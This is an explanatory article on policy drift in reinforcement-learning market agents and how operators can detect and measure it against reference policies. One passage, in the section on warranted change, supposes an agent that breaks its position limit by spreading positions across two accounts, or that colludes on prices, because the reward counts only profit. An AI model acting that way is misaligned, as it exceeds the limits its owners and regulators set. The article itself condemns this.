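# Policy drift in reinforcement-learning agents that act in changing markets: detection, diagnosis and control

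## How reinforcement-learning agents work in markets, and why conditions change under them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program, or agent, receives a description of its situation, acts, gets a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Banks and exchanges have used the method to trade and to design order types, and the ride-hailing company Lyft has used it to match drivers with riders.

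Markets are difficult for reinforcement-learning agents because an agent learns from past or simulated conditions, while prices, competitors and rules keep changing after it starts work. If engineers update the agent to keep up, its behaviour may also change in ways they did not intend. Policy drift is the accumulated change in how an agent would respond to the same observations. A simple trading agent can illustrate the few terms needed to discuss it.

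### An agent that trades euros against dollars

Liotet, Vidaich and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Hyper-Policy Optimization with Multiple Importance Sampling Regularization*, built an agent that trades the euro against the US dollar once a day. Each day it receives a *state*, the information on which it acts. Here the state has two parts: the position the agent already holds and the current exchange rate. Its *action* is the new position, any number from −1 to 1. At 1 the agent has bought the largest amount allowed, worth 100,000 dollars; at −1 it has bet the same amount on a fall; at 0 it holds nothing. The *reward* is the price gain less a trading fee:

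$$r_t = a_t\,(x^u_{t+1} - x^u_t) - f\,|a_t - x^c_t|$$

In this formula $a_t$ is the new position, $x^c_t$ the position carried over from the day before, $x^u_t$ the exchange rate and $f$ the fee, which is one dollar for a change of one full unit. Suppose the agent holds nothing, moves to 0.5, and the euro then rises by 0.2 percent. A full position would have gained 200 dollars, so the agent gains 100, pays a fee of 50 cents and receives a reward of 99.50. Moving from −1 to 1 costs two dollars whichever way the price goes. These fees are very low, so a policy that learned under them may well trade too often where costs are higher.

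The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the learned rule that gives each possible action a probability for each state. In their guide for investment managers, *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025) explain that some policies put all the probability on a single action. The agent aims to maximise the sum of rewards over time rather than the next reward alone. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With daily steps and a factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 dollars ten days ahead counts as about 90. Liotet and colleagues set the factor to 1 in their experiments, so a dollar earned on the last day counted as much as one earned on the first.

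Two functions express how good a situation is under a given policy. In the notation of Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, lightly adapted, they are

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

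$V$ is the expected total reward from a state if the agent follows its policy from there on. $Q$ is the expected total if the agent takes one particular action first and follows the policy afterwards. $V$ is therefore the average of $Q$ over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For example, a version of the trader that can only buy, stay out or sell might have $Q$ values of 30, 0 and −40 dollars for these actions in some state. If the policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, $V$ for that state is 21 + 0 − 4 = 17 dollars.

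Learning means correcting such estimates, or the policy itself, from experience. Q-learning, the best-known method of the first kind, applies the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ the size of the correction. If the estimate for buying stands at 30, the day brings a loss of 20 and the best action tomorrow looks worth 30, then with no discounting the evidence points to 10. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 the estimate falls from 30 to 28. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, and actor-critic methods learn a policy and a value function together.

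An exchange rate can take far too many values for a table, so modern agents usually store these functions in a neural network. The network generalizes from states the agent has encountered to states it has not. This is useful, but an update after a bad day at 1.10 dollars to the euro can also change what the agent would do at 1.20, even though it has no new experience at that rate.

### What a small trader can and cannot move

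The two parts of the state behave very differently. The agent sets its own position. The exchange rate belongs to the market context, the outside conditions, which for a better-informed agent would also include volatility, liquidity and the flow of other traders' orders. Liotet and colleagues write the separation as

$$P_t(x' \mid x, a) = P^c(x'^c \mid x^c, x^u, a)\; P^u_t(x'^u \mid x^u)$$

The left side is the probability of the next state. On the right, the action $a$ appears only in the factor for the agent's position, and the time index $t$ appears only in the factor for the market. The way prices move can therefore change over time, but never because of what this agent does.

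This is the small-trader assumption. Liotet and colleagues justify it by assuming that the agent's orders are negligible compared with the market's liquidity, which is hard to dispute for 100,000 dollars in EUR/USD. The assumption also makes testing much easier. If the agent doesn't affect prices, an engineer can run a different policy on the last 500 days of prices and work out what it would have earned.

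The assumption fails once orders are large or fast enough for others to notice. *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, engineers at JPMorgan, 2018) explains that a broker who fills a big order quickly moves the price, but the price may move against the broker on its own if the order is filled slowly.

The cost of an order can depend on who else is trading, as well as on its size. In the simulations of *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), agents had to sell a fixed quantity using, among other tools, limit orders, which trade only at a stated price or better. When the only other traders were noise traders, the agents placed these orders aggressively, at little cost. When tactical traders were also in the market, the agents placed more orders further from the best price or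 held them back.

Historical data are a poor guide to market impact because they do not show how the market would have reacted to an agent's orders. *Asynchronous Deep Double Duelling Q-Learning for Trading-Signal Execution in Limit Order Book* (2023) trained an agent on reconstructed exchange data. It identifies market impact as a difficulty for all such simulations and leaves larger orders to future work.

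### Frozen, retrained or always learning

Once an agent is live, its operator can leave the policy alone, replace it from time to time or let it keep learning. A *frozen policy* keeps the same parameters after deployment, though it can still act differently each day because the market context differs. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix" and point out that it worked well for systems such as the Go program AlphaGo, whose environments were stationary or easy to simulate, or whose deployments were short. In a market, a frozen policy risks *staleness*, the loss of value in an unchanged policy because the market has changed.

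Under *periodic retraining*, engineers update the policy at intervals and freeze it in between. Liotet and colleagues, for example, retrained their EUR/USD agents every 50 trading days. Behdin and colleagues sketch the result as a sawtooth, in which performance decays, recovers with retraining, and decays again. Their sketch doesn't plot measured data, and real trading results are far noisier.

Nasdaq uses reinforcement learning commercially to set the holding period for its Midpoint Extended Life Order, a hidden order priced halfway between the best bid and the best offer. The order can trade only after this short period, which protects its owner from trading just before the price turns. The US securities regulator, the SEC, approved the system in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023), which includes Nasdaq's account of how it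 works. Every 30 seconds, for each stock, the model either keeps the holding period or changes it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds, within a normal range of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds. Nasdaq retrains the model weekly, outside market hours, starting from the existing version, and discards the new version if it would do worse. Between retrainings, the model should make the same decision whenever it receives the same data about the same stock.

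A *continual learner* keeps updating its policy from live experience. The main example from a real marketplace is Lyft's matching system, deployed in 2021, which revises its value estimates from the outcomes of matches as they happen. Behdin and colleagues report that it brought Lyft more than 30 million dollars a year in additional revenue. They believe agents with a usable reward signal should never stop learning, but concede that there is no sharp line between continual learning and retraining, since a retraining schedule is itself a way of learning. They distinguish the two by whether the agent's own learning rule or people outside the agent determine when and how the policy changes.

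With retraining or continual learning there is soon more than one version of the policy, and an operator needs to know how far apart two versions are. The usual yardstick is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two policies is zero when they are equal. If the old policy gave buying and selling a probability of 0.5 each in some state, and the new one gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence of the new from the old is about 0.19. The divergence of the old from the new is about 0.22, so anyone who quotes a figure has to state the direction.

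### Four sources of change after deployment

Behdin and colleagues trace the changes that a deployed agent meets to four sources. They often arrive together, but they call for different responses.

One source of change is the agent's own effect on its surroundings. When Lyft's system sends a driver across town, it changes which drivers are free for the next rider. In finance, other participants respond to automated strategies, and some of them are learning too. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) trained a market maker, a trader that continuously quotes prices for both buying and selling, against an execution agent that was also learning. The execution agent's learning was enough to keep changing the market maker's environment during training. The EUR/USD trader avoids this only as long as the small-trader assumption holds.

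Outside dynamics can also change without the agent causing it. Traders use the word *regime* for a period, or a recurring type of period, in which market context and dynamics are roughly stable. Several months in which the euro moves by about 0.3 percent a day might form one regime, and a few weeks at 1 percent a day another. A frozen policy can still work in a new regime. For example, if volatility is one of the agent's inputs and the training data included enough turbulent days, the policy may already contain the right response.

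Changing conditions harm a policy when the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. Liotet and colleagues also tested their agents on an artificial price series in which each day's price is 0.9 times the previous day's, plus random noise. In such a series, a price of 2 tends to fall back to 1.8, and a policy that sells high makes money. If the 0.9 became 1, the price would be as likely to rise as to fall, and the same policy, with its parameters unchanged, would earn nothing on average and still incur fees.

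Goals change as well. Bacoyannis and colleagues describe brokers whose clients differ in urgency and risk tolerance, so the best way to execute an order depends on the client. The owner of the EUR/USD agent might begin by rewarding plain profit and later want steadier results. One common measure of steadiness is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns. An average of 6 percent a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 12 percent, gives a ratio of 0.5. Another measure is *drawdown*, the fall from an earlier peak. An account that drops from 110,000 dollars to 99,000 has a drawdown of 10 percent. A reward that penalises variable returns or drawdown may favour smaller positions in the same market where plain profit favoured large ones.

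Agents may also face situations that training never covered. Behdin and colleagues highlight rare events with very large losses, which an agent may in effect treat as impossible. Nasdaq's designers used a fixed rule instead of the learned policy for such moments. When a stock's price becomes extraordinarily unstable, or trading resumes after a halt, the rule sets the holding period to 12 milliseconds, far above the normal range.

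### How far public evidence of live use goes

Halperin and colleagues list the main financial applications as the execution of large orders, portfolio management, option hedging, algorithmic trading and market making. They also warn that many published studies are proofs of concept in simulators that leave out delays, imperfect data and other frictions of real trading. There is much less evidence of live use, and most of it comes from the firms themselves.

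Trade execution has the longest record among market uses of reinforcement learning. According to the futures-industry body FIA, JPMorgan reportedly began deploying LOXM, an equity execution program trained with reinforcement learning, in Europe in early 2017 and worldwide at the end of that year. Bacoyannis and colleagues confirmed in 2018 that the bank was running the second generation of its reinforcement-learning engine for placing limit orders. *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank later dropped a deep neural network for currency execution because of its complexity and problems with data interpretation.

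Royal Bank of Canada launched its execution platform Aiden in October 2020, and Markets Media's *RBC to expand AI based electronic trading platform* reported that clients were using it for US and Canadian shares. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes deep reinforcement learning that adjusts to trading conditions "in real-time". That wording could describe either a policy that keeps learning or a frozen policy that reads live data, a distinction that is crucial for understanding drift.

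Nasdaq's filing is far more precise about what changes and when. Its performance figures come from simulation, in which 20.3 percent more orders were filled and adverse price movement after trades fell by 11.4 percent. The headline improvement of 31.7 percent is the sum of these two figures. Regulatory approval shows that the exchange planned live use in detail, but it doesn't show how the policy has behaved since.

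These cases also do not show that the practice is common. In a 2023 study, the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, found that several trading firms under its supervision used machine learning on a large scale to predict prices, but it found no reinforcement learning that chose the actions itself. In the AFM's survey of 323 institutions, *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), proprietary traders reported using AI to optimise trading strategies as well as to predict prices. This could include reinforcement learning, but the survey does not establish that any of them use it.

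## What policy drift is and what it is not

The policy in use on day $t$, written $\pi_t(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it observes $s$. Policy drift is the accumulated change in these probabilities for the same observations. If an agent would have bought with a probability of 0.6 in March and would buy with a probability of 0.45 on the same figures in September, its policy has drifted. The definition does not depend on profit or on the cause of the change.

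The agent's trades alone cannot show whether its policy has drifted, because the agent almost never sees the same observation twice. A trading log shows how often the agent bought or sold, which depends on the market as well as the policy.

### Buying less often, with and without policy drift

The frequency of an action over some period is

$$p_t(a) = \sum_s d_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)$$

where $d_t(s)$ is the share of decisions at which state $s$ occurred. *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) uses the same product, with later steps discounted, to define how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. Adding it up over the states leaves the frequency of the action.

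Suppose a policy distinguishes only calm markets from stressed ones. It buys with a probability of 0.6 in calm markets and 0.2 in stressed ones, and 80 percent of days are calm. It therefore buys on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52 percent of days. Things could develop from there in several ways:

| | Calm days | Buys when calm | Buys when stressed | Buys overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 52% |
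| More stressed days | 50% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Calm buying falls | 80% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Offsetting changes | 80% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 52% |

When stressed days become more common, the agent's purchase rate falls to 40 percent without any policy drift. The rate is also 40 percent when the agent's buying probability in calm markets falls to 0.45, but in that case the policy has drifted. In the last row, the policy has changed in both kinds of market, but the changes cancel out, so anyone who watches only the purchase rate would miss the drift.

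Watching which states occur doesn't help either if the agent is a small trader. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves that when actions have no effect on what happens next, every policy produces the same mix of states. The EUR/USD trader comes close to this case, since its actions affect only its own position.

### When the market changes and the policy does not

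The second row of the table shows a shift in inputs. Researchers on supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict known answers, describe such changes in terms that are easily confused with policy drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines *concept drift* as any change over time in the joint distribution of the inputs $X$ and the correct answers $y$. A change in $p(X)$ is "virtual" drift, and a change in $p(y \mid X)$ is "real" drift. For a program that predicts whether the euro will rise tomorrow, a run of turbulent days would be virtual drift. It would be real drift if signals that used to precede a rise began to precede a fall.

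The distinction can affect how much retraining helps. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested several responses to change on artificial data streams. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. In one set of streams where the underlying rule had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862.

The $y$ in these formulas is the correct answer, which comes from the world. The agent's action is not a $y$ in this sense because the agent chooses it, so policy drift is not a kind of real concept drift. The closer counterpart of real drift in reinforcement learning is a change in market dynamics, that is, in the next state or reward that follows from a given state and action.

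Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, call such a change "model drift". Their "model" is the mathematical description of the environment, not the neural network. They look for model drift by comparing recent sequences of visited states with older ones, for instance by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into another. A difference points to the environment only if the policy has stayed the same. The reason is visible in a formula that Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, take from work on learning from stored data. Adapted to two periods with the same starting state, it reads

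$$\frac{\Pr_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{\Pr_{\text{old}}(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{P_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\tau$ is a whole sequence of states and actions. A sequence can become more or less likely through the market's factor, the policy's factor or both.

Not every change in the market is a reason to change the policy. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the mix of states can vary over time without altering the optimal $Q$ function, whereas changes in transitions and rewards do affect it. An increase in the number of stressed days alone therefore does not change the best response to a stressed day. However, an agent that met few stressed days in training may have learned a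 poor response to them, and it will lose money as they become more common even though the dynamics have not changed. Conversely, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, note that the best policy can change substantially while the states remain perfectly familiar.

In *staleness*, the market dynamics change while the policy stays fixed, so there is no policy drift. Fernández Vicente describes this risk for market makers. A frozen policy whose performance falls may still be close to the best available. *Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator* (2026), a study of trade execution on a simulated decentralised exchange, distinguishes a frozen policy's failure under new conditions from failure that persists even after the problem is solved again for those conditions. Suppose a policy used to save its owner 100 dollars a day and now saves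 40. If a retrained policy would save 90, retraining can recover most of the loss. If it would save only 45, most of the loss comes from a smaller opportunity.

Falling returns are a poor sign of policy drift because they can come from staleness, a less profitable market, unfamiliar conditions or bad luck. Steady returns don't prove that the policy is unchanged, either. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the highest-valued action changed while agents learned to play Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed it in about 10 percent of states. In Pong, the figure was still about 5 percent per update late in training, when the score had stopped changing.

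Over a whole training run, this adds up to about a million changes of action per state. The agent has at most 18 actions to choose from, so it must repeatedly return to earlier choices. Policy drift is the net difference between an earlier version of the policy and a later one, so such churn can change the policy many times and still leave little drift.

### Other meanings of the term

In recent work on training language models, "policy drift" usually refers to a gap between two nearly simultaneous versions of a policy, the one that gathered the experience and the updated one being trained on it. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines policy drift as the distance between these two versions, and *policy lag* as the age of the data-gathering version, counted in updates. A long lag need not mean much drift, because a version can be eight updates old and still behave almost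 identically to the current one.

*Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) likewise describes methods that separate "genuine policy drift" from "benign staleness". Staleness there refers to old training data, which has little to do with the staleness of a deployed trader using an old policy in a new market.

The training sense and the deployment sense both compare action probabilities on the same observations, but over very different spans. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four. A filter dropped any training example on which the current model had moved too far from the version that produced it. The gap between the two versions stayed under control throughout, but the model's average accuracy on two competition tests rose from 21.7 to 33.7 percent, so its overall behaviour had changed considerably. A trading agent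 could change as much over a year of small updates, each well within bounds.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines policy drift as the movement of the policy's sampling distribution away from the one the update assumes. The paper's diagnosis covers more than a lag between policy versions. Its agent learns only from experience that the current version has just produced, which removes that lag entirely, but training still includes a penalty for distance from the original model because repeated training on a small set of tasks can narrow the range of actions the policy explores. The owner of a live trading agent needs something close to this penalty, which compares the current policy with a fixed reference.

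An older usage comes from mirror learning, a theory of policy updates. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) explain that its "drift function" scores how significant the change from the current policy to a candidate policy is at a given state. The score is zero when the policy doesn't change, and training usually uses it to penalise large steps. It helps choose the next update but doesn't record how far the policy has already moved.

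### Where the policy ends and the observation begins

The definition depends on what counts as "the same observation". Engineers commonly scale a network's inputs by subtracting an average from each input and dividing by its standard deviation. If the euro's daily move has averaged 0.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.2, a day with a move of 1 percent reaches the network as (1 − 0.4)/0.2 = 3, an extreme value. After a turbulent quarter, a daily recalculation might give an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The same day would then reach the network as (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5, and the agent may treat it as ordinary. This is policy drift even if the network is frozen, because the agent's response to the same market has changed.

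Scaling can easily change by accident. The scaling tool in Gymnasium, a software library for reinforcement-learning environments, updates its averages at every step unless the user switches this off. This may be harmless during training. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), which revisits the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, recalculating the scaling after each episode made no significant difference. This was apparently because the network kept learning and adjusted to the changes, which a frozen network cannot do.

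Storing raw observations and running them through the whole system, including the scaling step, avoids this confusion. An operator who fed already scaled observations to the network would bypass the scaling step, which is the component that had changed. *SimBa* (2024) points to a related problem in training, where observations stored after scaling have different scales depending on when the program collected them.

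Memory is a harder case because a recurrent network carries an internal record, its hidden state, from one decision to the next. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called RL², in which the network's parameters stay fixed during a new task, but the agent still improves with experience because its hidden state adapts over several episodes.

Counting the whole past as part of the observation would mean that no agent ever drifts. Behdin and colleagues treat an agent this way, as a function from histories to action probabilities. The RL² agent responds in the same way to the same history, so it would not count as drifting. But neither would a continual learner, because its learning rule is fixed too and, apart from random numbers, an identical history would produce an identical policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gets around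 a similar difficulty by treating every agent as if it were searching through a set of fixed behaviours, and then asking whether the search ever stops.

A market operator can use a simpler rule by deciding in advance how much history an observation covers and treating anything the agent retains from before that period as part of the policy. If an observation covers the current trading session, a network that clears its memory every morning has no drift from this source, but one that carries its memory for months can drift even if its parameters are frozen. By the same rule, the scaling problem disappears if each observation includes the last 60 days of prices and the scaling uses only those days.

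### Replacements, and changes nobody sees

Some firms never update a live policy but replace it at intervals with a separately trained one. Drift is still possible even though each model is frozen, because $\pi_t$ is whichever policy is live on day $t$ and the definition applies to the sequence. Suppose the original model buys in calm markets with probability 0.60, and its five successors do so with probabilities of 0.57, 0.54, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.45. Each differs from its predecessor by only 0.03, so a reviewer who compares each model with the one before it may approve all five, although the last differs from the original by 0.15. Nasdaq's weekly rule of discarding a new version that would do worse is a sensible check on performance, but it would not by itself stop this kind of change.

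Such comparisons need a record of what actually ran. Hu and colleagues store the probability with which the live system chose each piece of text, because the software that trains a model and the software that runs it may give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish the policy that learning optimises from its implementation. In their taxonomy, a change in the implementation is a "shift" but ordinary learning is not. Either can cause policy drift, because either can change what the agent does with the same observation, but the remedies differ. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for their survey tested a change in implementation or in how the agent observes its surroundings.

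A policy's changes can also be confined to states that the agent never meets. Add a third condition to the example, a market crash, in which the original policy bought with a probability of 0.05 and the latest version buys with a probability of 0.70. If no crash occurs, $d_t$ is zero for that state and the agent still buys on 52 percent of days. This is policy drift by definition, though an average weighted by recent market conditions would measure it as zero. Drift of this kind is also a likely by-product of using neural networks. In one of the agents that Schaul and colleagues studied, each update used only 32 recorded steps but changed the preferred action in about 9 percent of the states they sampled. When they replaced the deep network with a linear function, far fewer preferred actions changed.

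The policy changes that deserve attention are those in states that are possible but rare. Someone has to choose these states deliberately, because recent data will not contain them. Differences on inputs that cannot occur, such as a negative volatility, are not worth investigating.

### Warranted change and who decides

Policy drift is not always a fault. Wang and colleagues describe learning in a changing environment as the pursuit of a moving target, the policy $u_t$ that is best at time $t$. They measure its movement as $\xi_t = \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities. If the best probability of buying in calm markets falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the probability of not buying rises by as much, and $\xi_t$ is 0.30. In a simplified version of the problem, their bound on the loss from each round is, up to constants,

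$$C_1\,\frac{\xi_t}{\lambda_t} + C_2\,\lambda_t$$

where $\lambda_t$ controls how much randomness the agent keeps in its actions. With too little, the agent is slow to follow the target, and with too much it keeps paying for experiments that a stable market doesn't require. The sum is smallest when $\lambda_t = \sqrt{C_1 \xi_t / C_2}$, so a target that moves four times as far calls for twice as much randomness. A policy that never changed would have no drift and, whenever the target moved, would fall behind.

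A change is warranted if it produces better results than the unchanged policy would under the present market dynamics and stays within the set limits. The fall in the probability of buying in calm markets from 0.60 to 0.45 may well be warranted if higher fees have made those purchases less worthwhile. It probably isn't if the agent had a few bad days in stressed markets and the resulting update also changed its behaviour in calm ones. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and a profitable month afterwards would not show which one had occurred.

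Some changes neither help nor harm. These are unwarranted, and they mean that test results from the old version no longer apply to the new one. Churn is easier to justify during training. When Schaul and colleagues removed both churn and deliberate random moves from an agent's play, performance often collapsed because the agent no longer tried enough different actions. But experimenting is riskier in a live market than in an Atari game, because every experiment is a trade with real money.

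A profitable change that breaks a rule is the clearest test of the second condition. Suppose an agent with a position limit of $100,000 learns to hold $150,000 across two accounts, and its returns rise. The change is still unwarranted, as it would be if a pricing agent learned to collude with its rivals. The reward cannot serve as the standard, because if it counts only profit, the learning algorithm will reinforce the breach.

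The standard has to come from people with authority over the agent. Its owner chooses the objective and the risk limits, and regulators and exchanges set rules that the owner cannot waive. Since goals and rules can change after deployment, a policy change that was unwarranted under one objective may be warranted under the next. If a regulator halves a position limit overnight, a frozen policy that used to comply can break the new limit without drifting.

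## Measuring how far a policy has moved

An operator can measure policy drift by running successive versions of an agent on the same stored observations and comparing the results. Because the inputs are identical, differences between versions cannot come from the market.

The operator begins by storing raw observations from each regime. These are the *reference states*. An approved version of the agent serves as the *reference policy*, and the operator records the probability it gives each action in each of these states. Every later version then goes through the same states, using the whole live system including the scaling of inputs. The last step is to compute a distance $d$ between the two sets of probabilities in each state and take the average:

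$$D_t = \sum_{i} w_i\; d\big(\pi_t(\cdot \mid s_i),\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_i)\big)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) uses the same average with equal weights to compare a network just before and just after an update, using data that the update did not use. Replacing the "before" network with an approved version makes the formula measure accumulated drift.

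Suppose the reference policy buys with probability 0.60 in calm markets, 0.20 in stressed markets and 0.05 in a crash, and the current version buys with probabilities 0.45, 0.20 and 0.70. The differences are 0.15, 0 and 0.65, which average 0.27 with equal weights. Weighting them by a recent period with 80 percent calm days, 20 percent stressed days and no crash lowers the average to 0.12.

### KL divergence, total variation and trades

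The differences in this example are *total variation* distances, which Schaul and colleagues use to measure policy change:

$$TV(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)|$$

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the same whichever policy is compared with the other. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a study of language-model agents, proves a limit on how much this distance can change expected scores. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation either version can reach, and the final score lies between 0 and 1, the expected scores differ by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^L$ after $L$ decisions. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.18 after 20 decisions, but 0.92 after 250 daily trading decisions, which excludes very little. The result requires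 a bound on the largest distance, so a small average over reference states is not enough.

KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, so it is sensitive to changes in actions that used to be very rare. If the probability of selling rises from 0.001 to 0.05 and the probability of holding falls by as much, total variation is 0.049 and the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.15. If selling rises from 0.50 to 0.549 instead, total variation is the same but KL divergence is only about 0.005. KL divergence is infinite when the new policy gives some probability to an action that had none under the reference policy, which makes it useless for deterministic policies. Tang and Berseth compare deterministic policies by the squared difference between their actions.

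Neither measure accounts for trade size. Suppose a version of the EUR/USD trader chooses between a full long position and a full short one, and its probability of going long falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The KL divergence is only 0.0008. But if the live system always takes the more probable action, the agent moves from 100,000 dollars long to 100,000 dollars short, a change in position of 200,000 dollars.

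The reverse can happen with a policy that draws its position from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and a fixed spread $\sigma$. The KL divergence between two such policies is

$$D_{KL} = \frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With a spread of 0.001, shifting the mean by 0.003 gives a KL divergence of 4.5, although the average position changes by only 300 dollars.

An operator should therefore also record the dollar difference between the two versions' positions, starting both from the same holding. This figure does not measure the difference in expected profit. An agent can switch between two actions because their estimated values are almost equal, and Schaul and colleagues found fewer switches with a learning method that widens the gap in estimated value between the best action and the next best. But a long and a short position with the same expected profit expose the owner to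 opposite risks.

### Choosing the reference states

A random sample of recent observations will consist mostly of ordinary days, so it is better to sample each regime separately and then add rare cases such as a crash, a trading halt or a sudden loss of liquidity. Each stored market situation should also appear with several holdings, because trading fees mean that the best action at a given exchange rate can depend on whether the agent is already long, flat or short.

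Some methods automatically search for revealing test cases. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of policies to select test cases that are solvable, varied and difficult. Using a group makes the tests more reusable, because a test that exposes one policy's flaws may be of little use for its successor. Regression fuzzing generates inputs on which two versions of a model disagree. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how to test learned environment models, mentions this technique. For a trading agent, the search needs to stay within market conditions that could occur.

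The right weights depend on the purpose. Weights that follow recent market conditions estimate how much current trading has changed, while equal weights for each regime keep rare crashes from having almost no effect on the average. The largest change in any state is worth reporting separately. Wang and colleagues use such a worst-case measure for the movement of the best policy, and they derive a limit on it from the change in rewards and transitions. The limit contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so it becomes very loose as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a randomness setting of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 in rewards alone, the limit is 10. Their measure can never exceed 2, so the owner of such an agent cannot use the limit to judge how much drift a market change would justify.

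The operator should also keep the result for every state. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* gives the example of a test whose overall classification stays the same even though one configuration has become worse and another has become better.

Reference states go out of date as new products, fees or trading rules appear. If the operator replaced the whole set, earlier and later values of $D_t$ would not be comparable, because a jump could come from the new states. The operator can avoid this by keeping a permanent core, adding new states regularly, and running the reference policy and the older versions on each addition. The reference states should also stay out of training, because penalising policy changes on them would lower the measured drift without ensuring that drift falls on other states.

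Even a good set of probes gives only partial assurance. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) defines policy equivalence relative to a chosen set of probes, so two versions that agree on every probe can still differ elsewhere. A random sample of 500 states will almost certainly include a changed one if the policy has changed in 1 percent of situations, but it has a 95 percent chance of missing a change that affects one situation in 10,000. Testing isolated states also does not reveal what happens when small differences lead the agent into different positions over several days.

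### Small updates that add up

Engineers often check each new version only against the one before it. Suppose a Gaussian policy has a spread of 0.1, or 10,000 dollars, and each update has a KL divergence of 0.0001. By the formula above, each update moves the mean position by 0.0141 spreads, or about 141 dollars. Each would be well below a per-update limit of 0.001.

After a hundred updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 1.41 spreads, or about 14,100 dollars. KL grows with the square of the distance, so the divergence from the original policy is 100² × 0.0001 = 1.0. If each update is equally likely to move the mean up or down, most of the movement cancels out. The average squared distance then grows in proportion to the number of updates, and the expected divergence is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

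Adding up the divergences of the individual updates gives 0.01 whether the updates all go the same way or go back and forth, so it would miss the steady drift. Adding up total variation gives about 0.56 in both cases. This is close to the true distance of 0.52 when the updates all go the same way, but it overstates the typical distance more than tenfold when they go back and forth. Only a direct comparison with a fixed reference, as in the KL penalty of Pu and colleagues, measures the distance correctly in both cases.

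A check on each update can also fail if it covers only the data used for that update. PPO, a widely used training method, has a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the policy. Tang and Berseth point out that an update may stay within this limit in the current training batch but exceed it, undetected, in other states.

### How much policies change in ordinary training

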